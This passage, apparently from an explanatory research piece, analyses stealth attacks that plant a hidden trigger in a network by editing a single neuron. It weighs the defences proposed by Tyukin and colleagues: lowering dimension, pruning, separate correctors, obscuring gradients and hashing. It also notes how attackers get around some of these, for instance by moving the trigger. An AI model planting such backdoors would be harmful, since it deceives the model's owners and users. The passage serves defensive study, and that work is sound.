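We also can't infer much about stealth attacks from these results, because an attacker who edits the weights directly needs no poisoned documents and changes only one neuron, whatever the model's size. All three studies measured attacks, so we can't tell from them whether targeted fixes become easier at the same rate.

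### Would lowering the dimension protect a model?

Tyukin and colleagues suggest that developers could convert wide parts of a trained network into deeper, narrower ones that compute the same function, or reduce the dimension during training. This would make stealth attacks harder in theory, but it has serious drawbacks.

Narrowing a layer has little effect on selectivity unless it also lowers the intrinsic dimension. If the feature vectors effectively fill only 20 dimensions, a layer of 1,000 numbers may represent them just as well as a layer of 4,096. Both the owner's corrections and the attacker's triggers would then be about as selective as before.

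If the intrinsic dimension does fall, both targeted fixes and hidden triggers become less selective. A drop from 40 to 20 raises the limit on false activations by a factor of 1,024. A random test might then find a trigger up to about a thousand times sooner, but each targeted fix might also disturb up to about a thousand times as many other prompts.

The owner is likely to lose more from a lower dimension, because the attacker can move the trigger but the owner can't move the error. In the MNIST tests, the attacker overcame the lower dimension by moving the trigger further from its target. According to the 2021 theorem, stealth attacks also remain possible in principle however low the dimension is, although they require impractical precision when it is very low.

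An owner could try to avoid this drawback by keeping corrections outside the narrow model, in a separate corrector. The corrector could use a richer set of features, and an attacker with access only to the model's file couldn't alter it. But it would take extra computation, and the owner would have to protect it too.

Pruning redundant neurons should hinder hidden attacks more than honest corrections. It removes neurons that an attacker could overwrite unnoticed, while the owner can still add a new block openly. But even the networks with only 10 neurons in the attacked layer usually had one that an attacker could replace. Pruning also wouldn't stop an attacker who adds a detector's weights to a working neuron, as the 2025 method does for some marks.

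Pruning before release only makes it harder to find a place for a trigger, whereas pruning afterwards may also remove an existing one.

Tyukin and colleagues also propose making accurate triggers harder to compute by hiding the gradients that guide the search and adding randomness. They acknowledge that an attacker may still find a trigger.

Their last proposal is to keep hashing a clean model while it runs, which could also catch changes to the copy in the computer's memory. Unlike using a lower dimension, this doesn't make honest corrections less selective, since the owner can record a new hash after each one.
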